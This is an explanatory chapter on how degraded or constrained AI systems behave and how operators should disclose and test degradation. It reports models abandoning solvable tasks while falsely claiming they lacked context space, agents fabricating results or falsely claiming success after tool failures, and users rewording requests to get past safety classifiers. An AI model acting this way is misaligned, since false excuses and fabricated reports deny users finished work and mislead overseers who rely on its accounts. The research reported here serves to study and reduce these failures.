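The best evidence on how models respond to information about their condition comes from limits on how much text they can process, not from compression. In September 2025, Cognition announced that it had to rethink the design of Devin, its programming agent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved so differently from earlier models. One reason, according to *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025), was that the model was aware of the length of its context and aggressively summarised its work as it neared the limit.

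In *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael recounts that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it seemed to be near its context limit. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave very precise figures. To fix this, Cognition enabled a context window of a million tokens. The company called the behaviour "context anxiety", a term that describes how the model acted and doesn't show that it felt anything.

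Anthropic found the same tendency in Sonnet 4.5, and summarising the earlier conversation was not enough to stop it. Its engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes from the old one, which made each run slower and more complicated. When they used the same setup with Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the resets were no longer useful.

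*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for this behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, up to 4,095 for 12 disks, but every solution fitted within the models' limits. The researchers used other models to identify attempts in which the solver claimed the task was too long for it. The table shows how many of each model's failures included this claim.

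| Model | Share of failures that cited a lack of room |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term, expressed this worry much less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Across all six models, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the model expressed the worry, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Even correct solutions were 54% longer when the model expressed it. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the tokens involved by about 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%.

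Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimate after each attempt, so the overestimate may not have come first, and an attempt that was going badly could have produced both the complaint and the wrong answer. Their training experiment is better evidence that the behaviour can change. After they trained GPT-OSS 20B on successful solutions without complaints, its complaint rate on five-disk puzzles fell from 28% to 12% and its accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, or two more puzzles out of 30. Training on all the successful solutions, including those with complaints, cut accuracy to 47%.

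Newer models still react to running out of context space, but in different ways. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models a live indicator of how full their context was and a tool for replacing old material with a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used the tool. With a 64,000-token window, it usually responded to a warning about space by giving its final answer, even though it could have made room and continued. GPT-6.1 Sol made much better use of the same information. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a 32,000-token window, it scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% when software managed it automatically.

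When Devoto and colleagues told the models to consider summarising only once their window was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically waited until its 128,000-token window was about 84% full. Without the instruction, it began at 29%. With windows of that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points below the automatic method when the instruction was left out, though the difference is uncertain because there were so few questions. An indicator of remaining space may therefore need to come with advice on when to act on it.

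### Whether knowing the budget helps

Telling an agent about its limit can also make no difference. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter coding model repair 136 faulty programs, four times each, under a limit of 1,532 tokens. As a placebo, they included an unrelated sentence about the programs being part of a batch, in case adding any sentence changed the results.

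| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No limit, apart from a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% |
| Limit enforced but not mentioned | 53.5% |
| Limit enforced, with the unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% |

Stating the limit appeared to help by 4 points, but an unrelated sentence, used as a placebo, did at least as well. A countdown after every attempt did no better than a neutral message (58.0% against 58.7%). Under a tighter limit, stating it lowered the repair rate by about 4 points compared with the placebo, a difference only just distinguishable from chance.

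Results for web-searching agents are more favourable. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that, by default, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether it had a budget of 30 tool calls or 100. It also reports that agents performed better once they took the budget into account, because they adapted their search strategy to it. The results may differ because Nabi and colleagues' limit allowed only about two attempts at a program, which left little to plan. An agent with 100 searches can choose between checking one lead thoroughly and trying several. It can also count its searches, which is hard to do with tokens.

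A more capable model won't necessarily be better at judging how much of its budget it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, the most and least they would still need to use, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35, but training improved the predictions. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the software reports how many tokens remain and how many the last step used, and the prompt requires the agent to begin each step by stating how many it will use.

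### How the information can do harm

A model that wrongly judges itself to be degraded may give up work it could have finished, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it underestimated its remaining tokens. A faulty label, or a sensor used on an unfamiliar processor, could have the same effect, though these experiments did not test how models react to being told they are compressed.

A true label can make a system too cautious if the software already corrects the model's confidence for the damage. Suppose a compressed copy is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, so the operator has set the software to treat 0.9 as 0.7. The operator then adds a label about the compression, and the model starts to report 0.7 for the same answers. If the software still applies the old correction, it might reduce 0.7 to 0.5. If the system declines questions when the corrected confidence is below 0.6, it would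 now decline questions it gets right 70% of the time. The operator has to refit the correction with the label in place.

A model can also use its degradation as an excuse. In two-thirds of its failures on the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek R1 cited a lack of space that it did not face. A model that knows it is running at 4 bits might similarly blame its precision for a mistake the original model would also have made, or for abandoning a tedious task. Operators can check some of these explanations against the software's records, which might show that an agent that claimed to have run out of space had filled only 20% of its context window. An explanation that cites precision is harder to check, because someone has to run the same task on the original model.

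A label describing a model's condition is safer when paired with an instruction about what to do. For agents whose software automatically summarises old material, Anthropic suggests telling Claude that this will happen and that it should not stop early. Informing a model of its condition could also change its behaviour if the condition suggests that it is being tested.

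## Telling users and handing the task over

The software that informs a model of its condition can also inform the user. In June 2026, Anthropic told users when it gave them weaker answers on some topics but deliberately did not tell them on another. In the dispute that followed, people made the main arguments for and against hiding degradation.

### Open and hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available. Because a model this strong could help someone attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon, Anthropic screened every request with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8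 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened and that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. According to the original system card (the safety document published with the model), quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguards for this topic "will not be visible to the user". Fable itself would answer, but less well. Anthropic could weaken its answers by rewriting the prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's activations, or attaching a small trained add-on to its weights. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

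Press accounts blurred the difference between handing a request to another model and secretly weakening the first one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that these requests would go to a less capable model, but the original system card ruled that out. The difference matters because users who know that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer can look up how well it performs, while users of a secretly weakened Fable would look up Fable's scores and be misled.

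Weakening a model while it runs can also have side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and behaviour the company describes as apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase that behaviour.

Anthropic said it restricted the topic because Fable could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used an open fallback, as it did for biology. It accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the open safeguards, though it found them frustrating.

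A hidden safeguard also causes problems for users whose requests it doesn't affect. Although it affects only three requests in 10,000, any engineer who gets a poor answer about training infrastructure can't tell whether Anthropic weakened the model or the model made an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. On June 11 it revised the system card to match.

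### The case for hiding a safeguard

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one by rewording a request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to get right. Because a hidden safeguard doesn't give people this feedback, Anthropic said it could target the safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and catch very few harmless requests.

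The biology safeguards show how much a broad filter can take away from users. Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Users had this filter for two months before Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

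However, the visible safeguard for frontier AI development seems to have stayed fairly precise. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists it among the categories with low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. If that is right, Anthropic gave up less precision than it had feared, but this is the company's own account, and it does not publish the false positive rate.

Anthropic's argument also depends on there being an attacker. A host that serves a 4-bit copy of a model, or a chatbot that switches to a smaller model at a usage limit, has no attacker to hide the change from. Even when there is one, a notice can name the model and the general topic without revealing which words triggered the switch.

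### What a fallback notice contains now

When a request in Anthropic's apps falls back to a weaker model, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. That suits someone who would rather reword a question than get a weaker answer, but it could leave an overnight coding job paused until morning.

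The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page the user has never seen can trigger a fallback. Telling the user that "your request" caused it would be confusing in that case.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notices for the newer models Opus 5 and 5.5, though attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback.

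Developers who use the models through the API have to do more themselves. By default, their software receives a refusal with a category such as "cyber", and they must opt in to have another model answer. The response then includes the name of the model that wrote it and marks where one model took over from another. But for about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's servers may send later turns straight to the weaker model, and those replies don't include the mark. The developer's software therefore has to check the model's name on every reply, or the user will see one notice and then unlabelled answers.

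The handover can also lose information. If Fable stops partway through a reply that is already appearing on the screen, the fallback model has to continue from the text written so far, without receiving the reasoning behind it.

### Benchmark scores that mixed two models

The fallback made Fable hard to test because the published scores combine results from two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

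In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and system administration, 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and stayed there until the end. Fable scored 84.3%. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the fallback, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The fallback thus lowered Fable's score by about 3.7 points, removing most of the 5.3-point lead it would otherwise have had over Opus 4.8.

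An average score can hide a much larger loss in one subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once counting those questions as failures.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

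A developer without a fallback would notice little difference in most work but get no answer to a large share of science questions. A notice that gave only the change in the overall score would be accurate but nearly useless to a chemist.

In tests on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, Opus 4.8 took over some tasks from Fable. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable with work that Opus had done. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the switch.

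Testers can now at least make the mix of models explicit, using a setting that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has added to its evaluation software to list the fallback models a test may use.

### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

Users can also misjudge a model when nobody intends to hide anything. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, which it called an autoswitcher, that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router was down for part of August 7. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Users judged GPT-5 by the answers they got, although the models themselves had not changed.

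If each reply had shown which model wrote it, users could have seen that the fast model was handling their hardest questions. They could then have reported a routing fault instead of complaining that GPT-5 was disappointing. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem that month, when a routing bug led to contradictory complaints that were hard to trace.

Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on the reasoning mode by hand. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that he also pledged to increase access to reasoning and bring back the option of using older models. The manual control matters as much as the label, because a user who learns that the wrong model is answering needs a way to switch to the right one. Labels soon became useful for another reason, because OpenAI planned to have smaller versions of GPT-5 take over when users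 reached their message limits, starting the following week (The Decoder, 2025).

### Writing a notice that people can use

A useful notice states what has changed, which tasks it affects and what the user can do about it. Anthropic's current notice covers the first and third points fairly well by naming the new model and letting the user switch back, but the user still has to guess how much worse the answer might be.

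Suppose the student's study aid has moved to a smaller model during a busy afternoon. The notice might read: "A smaller model is answering until 3 p.m. It gets about seven in ten dates right, compared with nine in ten normally. Check dates before you use them, or ask again later." To write the middle sentence, the operator must already have tested the smaller model on questions about dates.

The notice also has to reach the person who will rely on the answer. In a chat, the software should show it beside the reply, so the user sees it before acting. When an agent works overnight, nobody is watching the screen, so the software should put the notice in the final report and list the files the weaker model changed. A log entry is enough for an engineer investigating a fault, but not for a colleague who merges the code the next morning.

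Many products carry a permanent disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". It appears whether the system is working normally or degraded, so users can't tell from it which is the case. People also tend to stop reading a message that appears with every reply.

A notice about degradation can become just as routine if it appears too often. Suppose a compressed copy is as good as the original on 90 of the student's 100 questions and worse on ten, all of them about dates. If the notice appears on all 100 replies, a careful student checks 90 answers unnecessarily, and one who has learned to ignore it doesn't check the ten that need it. The software should show the notice only on questions about dates, even if it sometimes fails to recognise one. If testing finds no measurable loss, as with many 8-bit copies, an entry in the product's documentation is probably enough.

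Even a specific notice may not be enough, as Anthropic found when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. An operator who knows the weaker setting is unsuitable for a task should change it rather than rely on each user to do so.

### The San Francisco blackout

When a user can't judge an answer, the system can defer to someone who can. This works only if that person has time to respond, which was a problem for Waymo's robotaxis when too many requests arrived together.

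On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. The requests backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for replies.

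Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It gave no figures for how many cars had been stuck or for how long. It blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage, which is plausible, although the company has an interest in that conclusion.

The cars had lost an input they normally rely on, though they had no internal fault. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. Each check takes little staff time, but the checks became a problem when a large fleet met thousands of dark junctions in a day. Waiting for remote staff helped to block the streets during the blackout, whereas a wait of a few seconds could have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash.

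Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests to remote staff, but whether it is safe depends on how often the staff had been correcting the cars. If they approved nearly every request unchanged, the checks mostly added delay, but if they regularly stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, removing checks adds risk. Waymo did not publish the correction rate, which any operator should measure before dropping a confirmation step.

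### Why reviewers fall behind

A company usually decides how many reviewers to employ based on an ordinary day. On such a day, systems run into problems at different times and for different reasons, but a shared fault makes them all need review at once.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each asks a person for help about once every 1,000 minutes, for a total of about ten requests a minute. Twenty reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each request can clear 40 a minute, which seems like plenty, since chance alone would almost never produce more than 20. Then the host starts serving a damaged copy of the model, and each agent asks for help once every 200 minutes. The reviewers now get 50 requests a minute, ten more than they can clear.

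If *a* requests arrive each minute and reviewers clear *r*, then after *t* minutes

backlog = (*a* − *r*) × *t*

wait for a new request = backlog / *r*

After half an hour, 10 × 30 = 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes. After an hour, the wait is 15 minutes. The wait keeps growing for as long as the fault lasts, even though the reviewers handle four-fifths of the demand. If engineers fix the fault after half an hour and requests return to ten a minute, the reviewers need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

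Reviewers could keep up by spending 24 seconds on each request instead of 30, but they would have less time to notice mistakes just when the agents are making more of them. In the worst case, they would approve everything, and human review would delay the work without giving the company much protection.

Sorting the queue is safer. If five of the 50 requests each minute concern actions that nobody can undo, the reviewers can answer those first, almost immediately. After half an hour, the other requests then wait about 8.6 minutes instead of 7.5. Software should sort the requests using a fixed list of actions, because a damaged model may misjudge which of its own requests are urgent.

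The agents can also ask less often as the queue grows. In the earlier example of a confidence threshold, a wrong answer lost four points and deferring to a source that was right 90% of the time was worth 0.5 points before accounting for delay. If each minute of waiting reduces that value by 0.05 points, then with a half-minute wait the system should answer by itself only when it is at least 89.5% confident. With a wait of 7.5 minutes, deferring is worth only 0.125 points and the threshold falls to 82.5%. At ten minutes, deferring is worth no more than saying "I don't know", so the system should stop joining the queue and abstain from questions it is less than 80% confident about.

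This rule relieves the reviewers automatically, provided the operator has first corrected the system's confidence scores for the damage.

Handing the task to a stronger or undamaged model can fail, because that model has capacity limits too. Anthropic's API skips an overloaded fallback model and returns the original refusal. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough fallback capacity for the number of refusals they expect. A developer who plans for a normal day could still lose the fallback when a classifier starts to flag far more requests than usual.

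### Choices to fix in advance

An operator should decide in advance whom the system will ask for help. That person or model needs the skill to answer and should not be affected by the same fault. Asking a larger model on the same faulty host may only produce a second damaged answer. The system should state what has changed, what decision is needed and what will happen if nobody replies, so that a reviewer can deal with the request in 30 seconds without reading the whole session.

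How long to wait depends on how quickly the delay does harm, and what to do after that depends on which action is safest without further advice. One reasonable set of choices for the four tasks discussed earlier would be:

| Task | Whom to ask | How long to wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a drug dose | The pharmacist on duty | As long as the nurse safely can | Abstain and point to the reference book |
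| Database switch already under way | The engineer on call | Two minutes | Run the tested script that completes the switch |
| Conversation with a person in crisis | A trained member of staff | Keep replying in the meantime | Stay in the narrow role and repeat the crisis line's number |
| Overnight coding job | The developer responsible for the code | Ten minutes | Save the last tested version with a note, then stop |

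Ordinary software should run the timer and carry out the final step, since a model that has lost part of its memory may have no record of asking for help. The default also has to suit each action, not just the task as a whole. The script can complete the database switch without a reply, but the agent should not delete the old column of names until somebody answers, because keeping it for another day does no harm.

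## Testing the behaviour before release

After setting a threshold, writing a notice and choosing whom the system will ask for help, an operator still has to check that the degraded system behaves as planned. Tests of the system at full capability show little about this, as do tests of one compressed copy if users may also get a fallback model or lose a tool.

### A test plan

1. List every configuration the service may run. If the student's study aid has two precisions, a main and a fallback model, two thinking budgets and a search tool that may be down, it has 16.
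2. Give all of them a short test. Save the full test for the most common ones and for combinations that tend to occur together, such as a fallback model with a lower thinking budget during an outage.
3. Degrade the system the way it will happen in use. Switch models halfway through a conversation, cut off search after an agent's first few calls, and leave some sessions idle for over an hour.
4. Check that the degradation took effect.
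5. Score errors, over-abstention, refusal and disclosure separately.
6. If the model reports on its own condition, compare its reports with controls.
7. Give the model false information about its condition and see what changes.
8. Repeat the tests on a kind of degradation that played no part in the design.
9. Estimate how many alarms will be false in real use.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) set the tools of four AI agents to fail in 2,100 runs. In 118 of these, the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail. One fault, which cut the returned data short, occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. The researchers included both kinds of run in their results, which probably makes the agents look a little more robust than they are.

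The same experiment shows why it matters to test degradations in combination. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of runs. When the researchers also stopped them from reasoning in writing before each action, that rate rose to 25.6%, while the share of correct results stayed at about 46%. A test that measured only correct results would not have detected the increase.

A configuration also includes the fixed text that the software wraps around each message. The precision sensor in *Do You Feel Dizzy?* depends on a special token in that text. When an unused token replaced it, the modified Qwen3 named the right format in only 21 of 216 trials, no better than guessing, and Llama did so in 48. A host that used its own wrapper text would get wrong reports and no error message.

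### Four separate scores

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Errors | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
| Over-abstention | Questions the system declined but would have got right, as a share of all those it would have got right |
| Refusal | Share of harmful requests refused, with harmless lookalikes counted separately |
| Disclosure | Share of degraded sessions in which the user gets a correct notice, and share of healthy ones in which the user gets a false one |

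To measure over-abstention, the tester has to make the system answer the questions it declined and grade those answers too.

Combining these into one score can reward a system that ignores the question. Suppose one system declines everything, while a second refuses 80% of harmful requests, abstains on 22 of 30 questions it can't answer, and correctly answers 80% of the questions it can answer, abstaining on the other 20%. The table shows how many of 100 items each system handles correctly in two tests.

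| Test | Harmful requests | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Declines everything | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 78 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 78 |

The useless system wins test A only because it should decline most of the items. The rule based only on how much text the compressor had kept beat a trained model for a similar reason. A combined score can also hide a drop in refusals when quality stays steady, as in Kadadekar's hidden-danger copies.

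Even the separate error score depends on the mix of questions. The second system gives eight wrong answers in each test, but they make up 33% of its answers in test A and 17% in test B. The test questions should therefore resemble the product's real traffic.

Known answers help judges grade runs consistently. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two AI judges to classify how each run had gone wrong, the judges agreed on 67% of runs. They agreed on 94% when they instead compared the final answer with the right one and labelled the result as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

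### Controls for a model's reports about itself

A model that always says yes when asked whether it is degraded will catch every degraded session. Ferrara, who altered one internal component at a time and asked models whether anything had changed, therefore paired each altered run with a sham run, in which the prompt was the same but nothing was altered. If *H* is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change and *F* is the share of sham runs in which it does, then

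*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores zero.

Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs. Its *d′* was 0.37 over 74 pairs, which looks like a weak ability to detect changes, but 0.02 in a larger test of 3,646 pairs. Unreadable replies can also distort the result. Over 11,216 pairs from two models, Ferrara got a *d′* of 0.004 after dropping these replies and −0.12 after counting them as no evidence of a change. Testers should decide how to handle unreadable replies before seeing the results.

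The second control is a random disturbance with the same impact as the real change. It shows whether a model recognises a particular fault or reacts to any disruption. The disturbance should match the real change in effect, not just size, because a random change of the same size usually does less damage. Ferrara tried to match the effect on the model's next-word predictions and came within about 1% for Qwen2.5 7B, but overshot by 40% for Mistral and matched only size for the other six models. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after the random disturbance than after the targeted one. Phi-4, for example, reported a change in 58.0% of trials after the random disturbance and 29.5% after the targeted one. An operator who only wants a general alarm may not mind this, but shouldn't trust such a model to name the cause.

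The third control is an observer, another copy of the model that sees only the visible text. If the observer detects the problem equally well, the first model may be relying on its own bad output, which an outside monitor could also check. Ferrara used only the weakest of three planned observers, and in the main test it saw only the task, because the model had not yet written anything. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on detection than their observers, but neither could tell altered runs from shams. Beating an observer therefore means little unless the model also passes the sham test.

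After these controls, none of the eight models could usefully report the changes. The pooled data from the larger test rule out an AUROC more than 0.15 percentage points above chance. The test could detect the ability where it existed, since a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained for the task reported all 100 alterations and gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials.

The last control is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave each model ten words or word fragments and, in some trials, added a concept vector to the activations at one of them. The models had to name that position or answer "none". They named the right position 44 to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

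The researchers then mixed internal activity from two runs with injections at different positions. One group of attention heads, which they call gate heads, mainly affects whether the model reports an injection, and another, the router heads, mainly affects which position it names. When the two groups carried different positions, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' in 3 to 5%. The reports did depend on the internal state, as they did when Dai and Fan rewrote their sensor's code.

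These models had favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and the injections were three to six times as large as the original activations. Injections of the same size in random directions produced hardly any more reports than no injection. Models may therefore struggle to detect quantization, since rounding errors probably resemble a random direction more than a concept. LawZero's models did detect random noise, but the noise affected many layers at once.

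### Two tests of belief

A model's behaviour may depend on what the prompt says about its condition, on its actual condition, or on both. To separate these effects, a tester can tell a healthy model that it is degraded and tell a degraded one that it is healthy. Suppose the study aid's coverage comes out like this:

| Actual condition | Told it is healthy | Told it is degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 55% |
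| Degraded | 89% | 54% |

Telling the model it is degraded lowers its coverage by 35 percentage points, while actually degrading it changes coverage by only one. A healthy model wrongly labelled as degraded would therefore decline about 39% of the questions it normally answers, and a degraded model with no label would answer almost as often as before. A better model would answer less when degraded, even if told it was healthy, because its confidence would fall on questions it could no longer answer correctly.

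The tester should check all four scores in each case. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests when told it is healthy, its safety depends on that label being accurate. An unrelated sentence of similar length is also worth adding as a placebo, because such a sentence did at least as well as a stated limit in Nabi and colleagues' coding experiment.

### Holding out whole kinds of degradation

Splitting the test examples at random can make a detector look far more general than it is. Izawa and colleagues trained an add-on for reporting a model's numerical precision. It was always right on 20 wordings it had not seen in training, even alongside questions from new sources, but it failed on unfamiliar quantization methods. The training also made healthy 16-bit models more likely to describe themselves as quantized or abnormal.

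The study aid's developer could tune the aid's behaviour on quantized copies and fallback models, and keep cache compression for the final test. If the developer changes the system in response to that test, cache compression is no longer unseen, and the next test needs a different kind of degradation.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 2% of sessions are degraded, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm in 10% of healthy sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it raises 190 true alarms and 980 false ones, so the share of true alarms is

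190 / (190 + 980) ≈ 16%

In a test where half the sessions were degraded, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be true. A tester therefore has to recalculate this figure for real traffic.

A model that becomes cautious at every alarm would be cautious in 1,170 sessions, 980 of them healthy. Suppose it declines two questions in each of these sessions that it would have got right, and three more in each of the 190 degraded sessions that it would have got wrong. It would lose 2,340 right answers and avoid 570 wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses four points and a right one gains one, caution would save 2,280 points and forgo 2,340, so the operator would do slightly better to ignore the alarms.

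It makes more sense for an alarm to trigger a second check, such as a few test questions with known answers. If that check has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 65% of the sessions that fail both are degraded. Asking the model the same question again would not provide an independent check. With a single detector, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2% for half the alarms to be true.

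### What agents do when a tool fails

An agent whose tool fails can report the failure, try again or find another route, or make up a result. Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on 30 tasks using real files and databases. Each task had another route to the answer. The table shows results for six of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct result | False or unsupported result | Reported failure or gave no result |
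|---|---|---|---|
| Data cut short | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Incomplete data was the most dangerous fault because it looked like a normal result. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. In a separate comparison that varied only the tool's output, agents fabricated results in 35% of runs with partial data, about 20% of runs with an empty result, and 16% of runs with an explicit denial.

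Agents that recovered at similar rates could differ widely in how often they fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the right result in 63% of runs and fabricated in 19%, while DeepSeek V4 got the right result in 68% and fabricated in 5.5%.

Most agents hardly retried. Agents fabricated in 7% of runs where they repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 21% of runs where they retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because the second group includes runs where the agent received incomplete data without an error and so had no failed call to retry.

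*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) also found that a clear error message makes a large difference. The study had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned a usable value. It counted a reply as dishonest if the model stated an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding it. When the tool reported an error, none of the model's replies were dishonest. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% were. The rate was 8.1% when the tool returned no data at all and 3.5% when its output was cut off before the value. The 3.5% result doesn't contradict the sales example, because the agent there still had enough rows to calculate a plausible total.

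Even when an error is visible, a model may not report it if the user demands an answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user insisted on a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral.

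Both studies reduced the problem by requiring the model to report on the failure. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line saying whether retrieval had worked before it answered, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action), which cut false claims of success to 0.8%. But every tool in both tests failed, so a model that always reported failure could have done just as well. An operator has to run the same instruction with working tools to find out how often it makes the model reject good data.

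Such instructions may also fail when data is incomplete. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was cut short. The agents had no sign that anything was missing. Ordinary software can often detect the gap by comparing the number of rows received with the number expected, and return an error if they differ.
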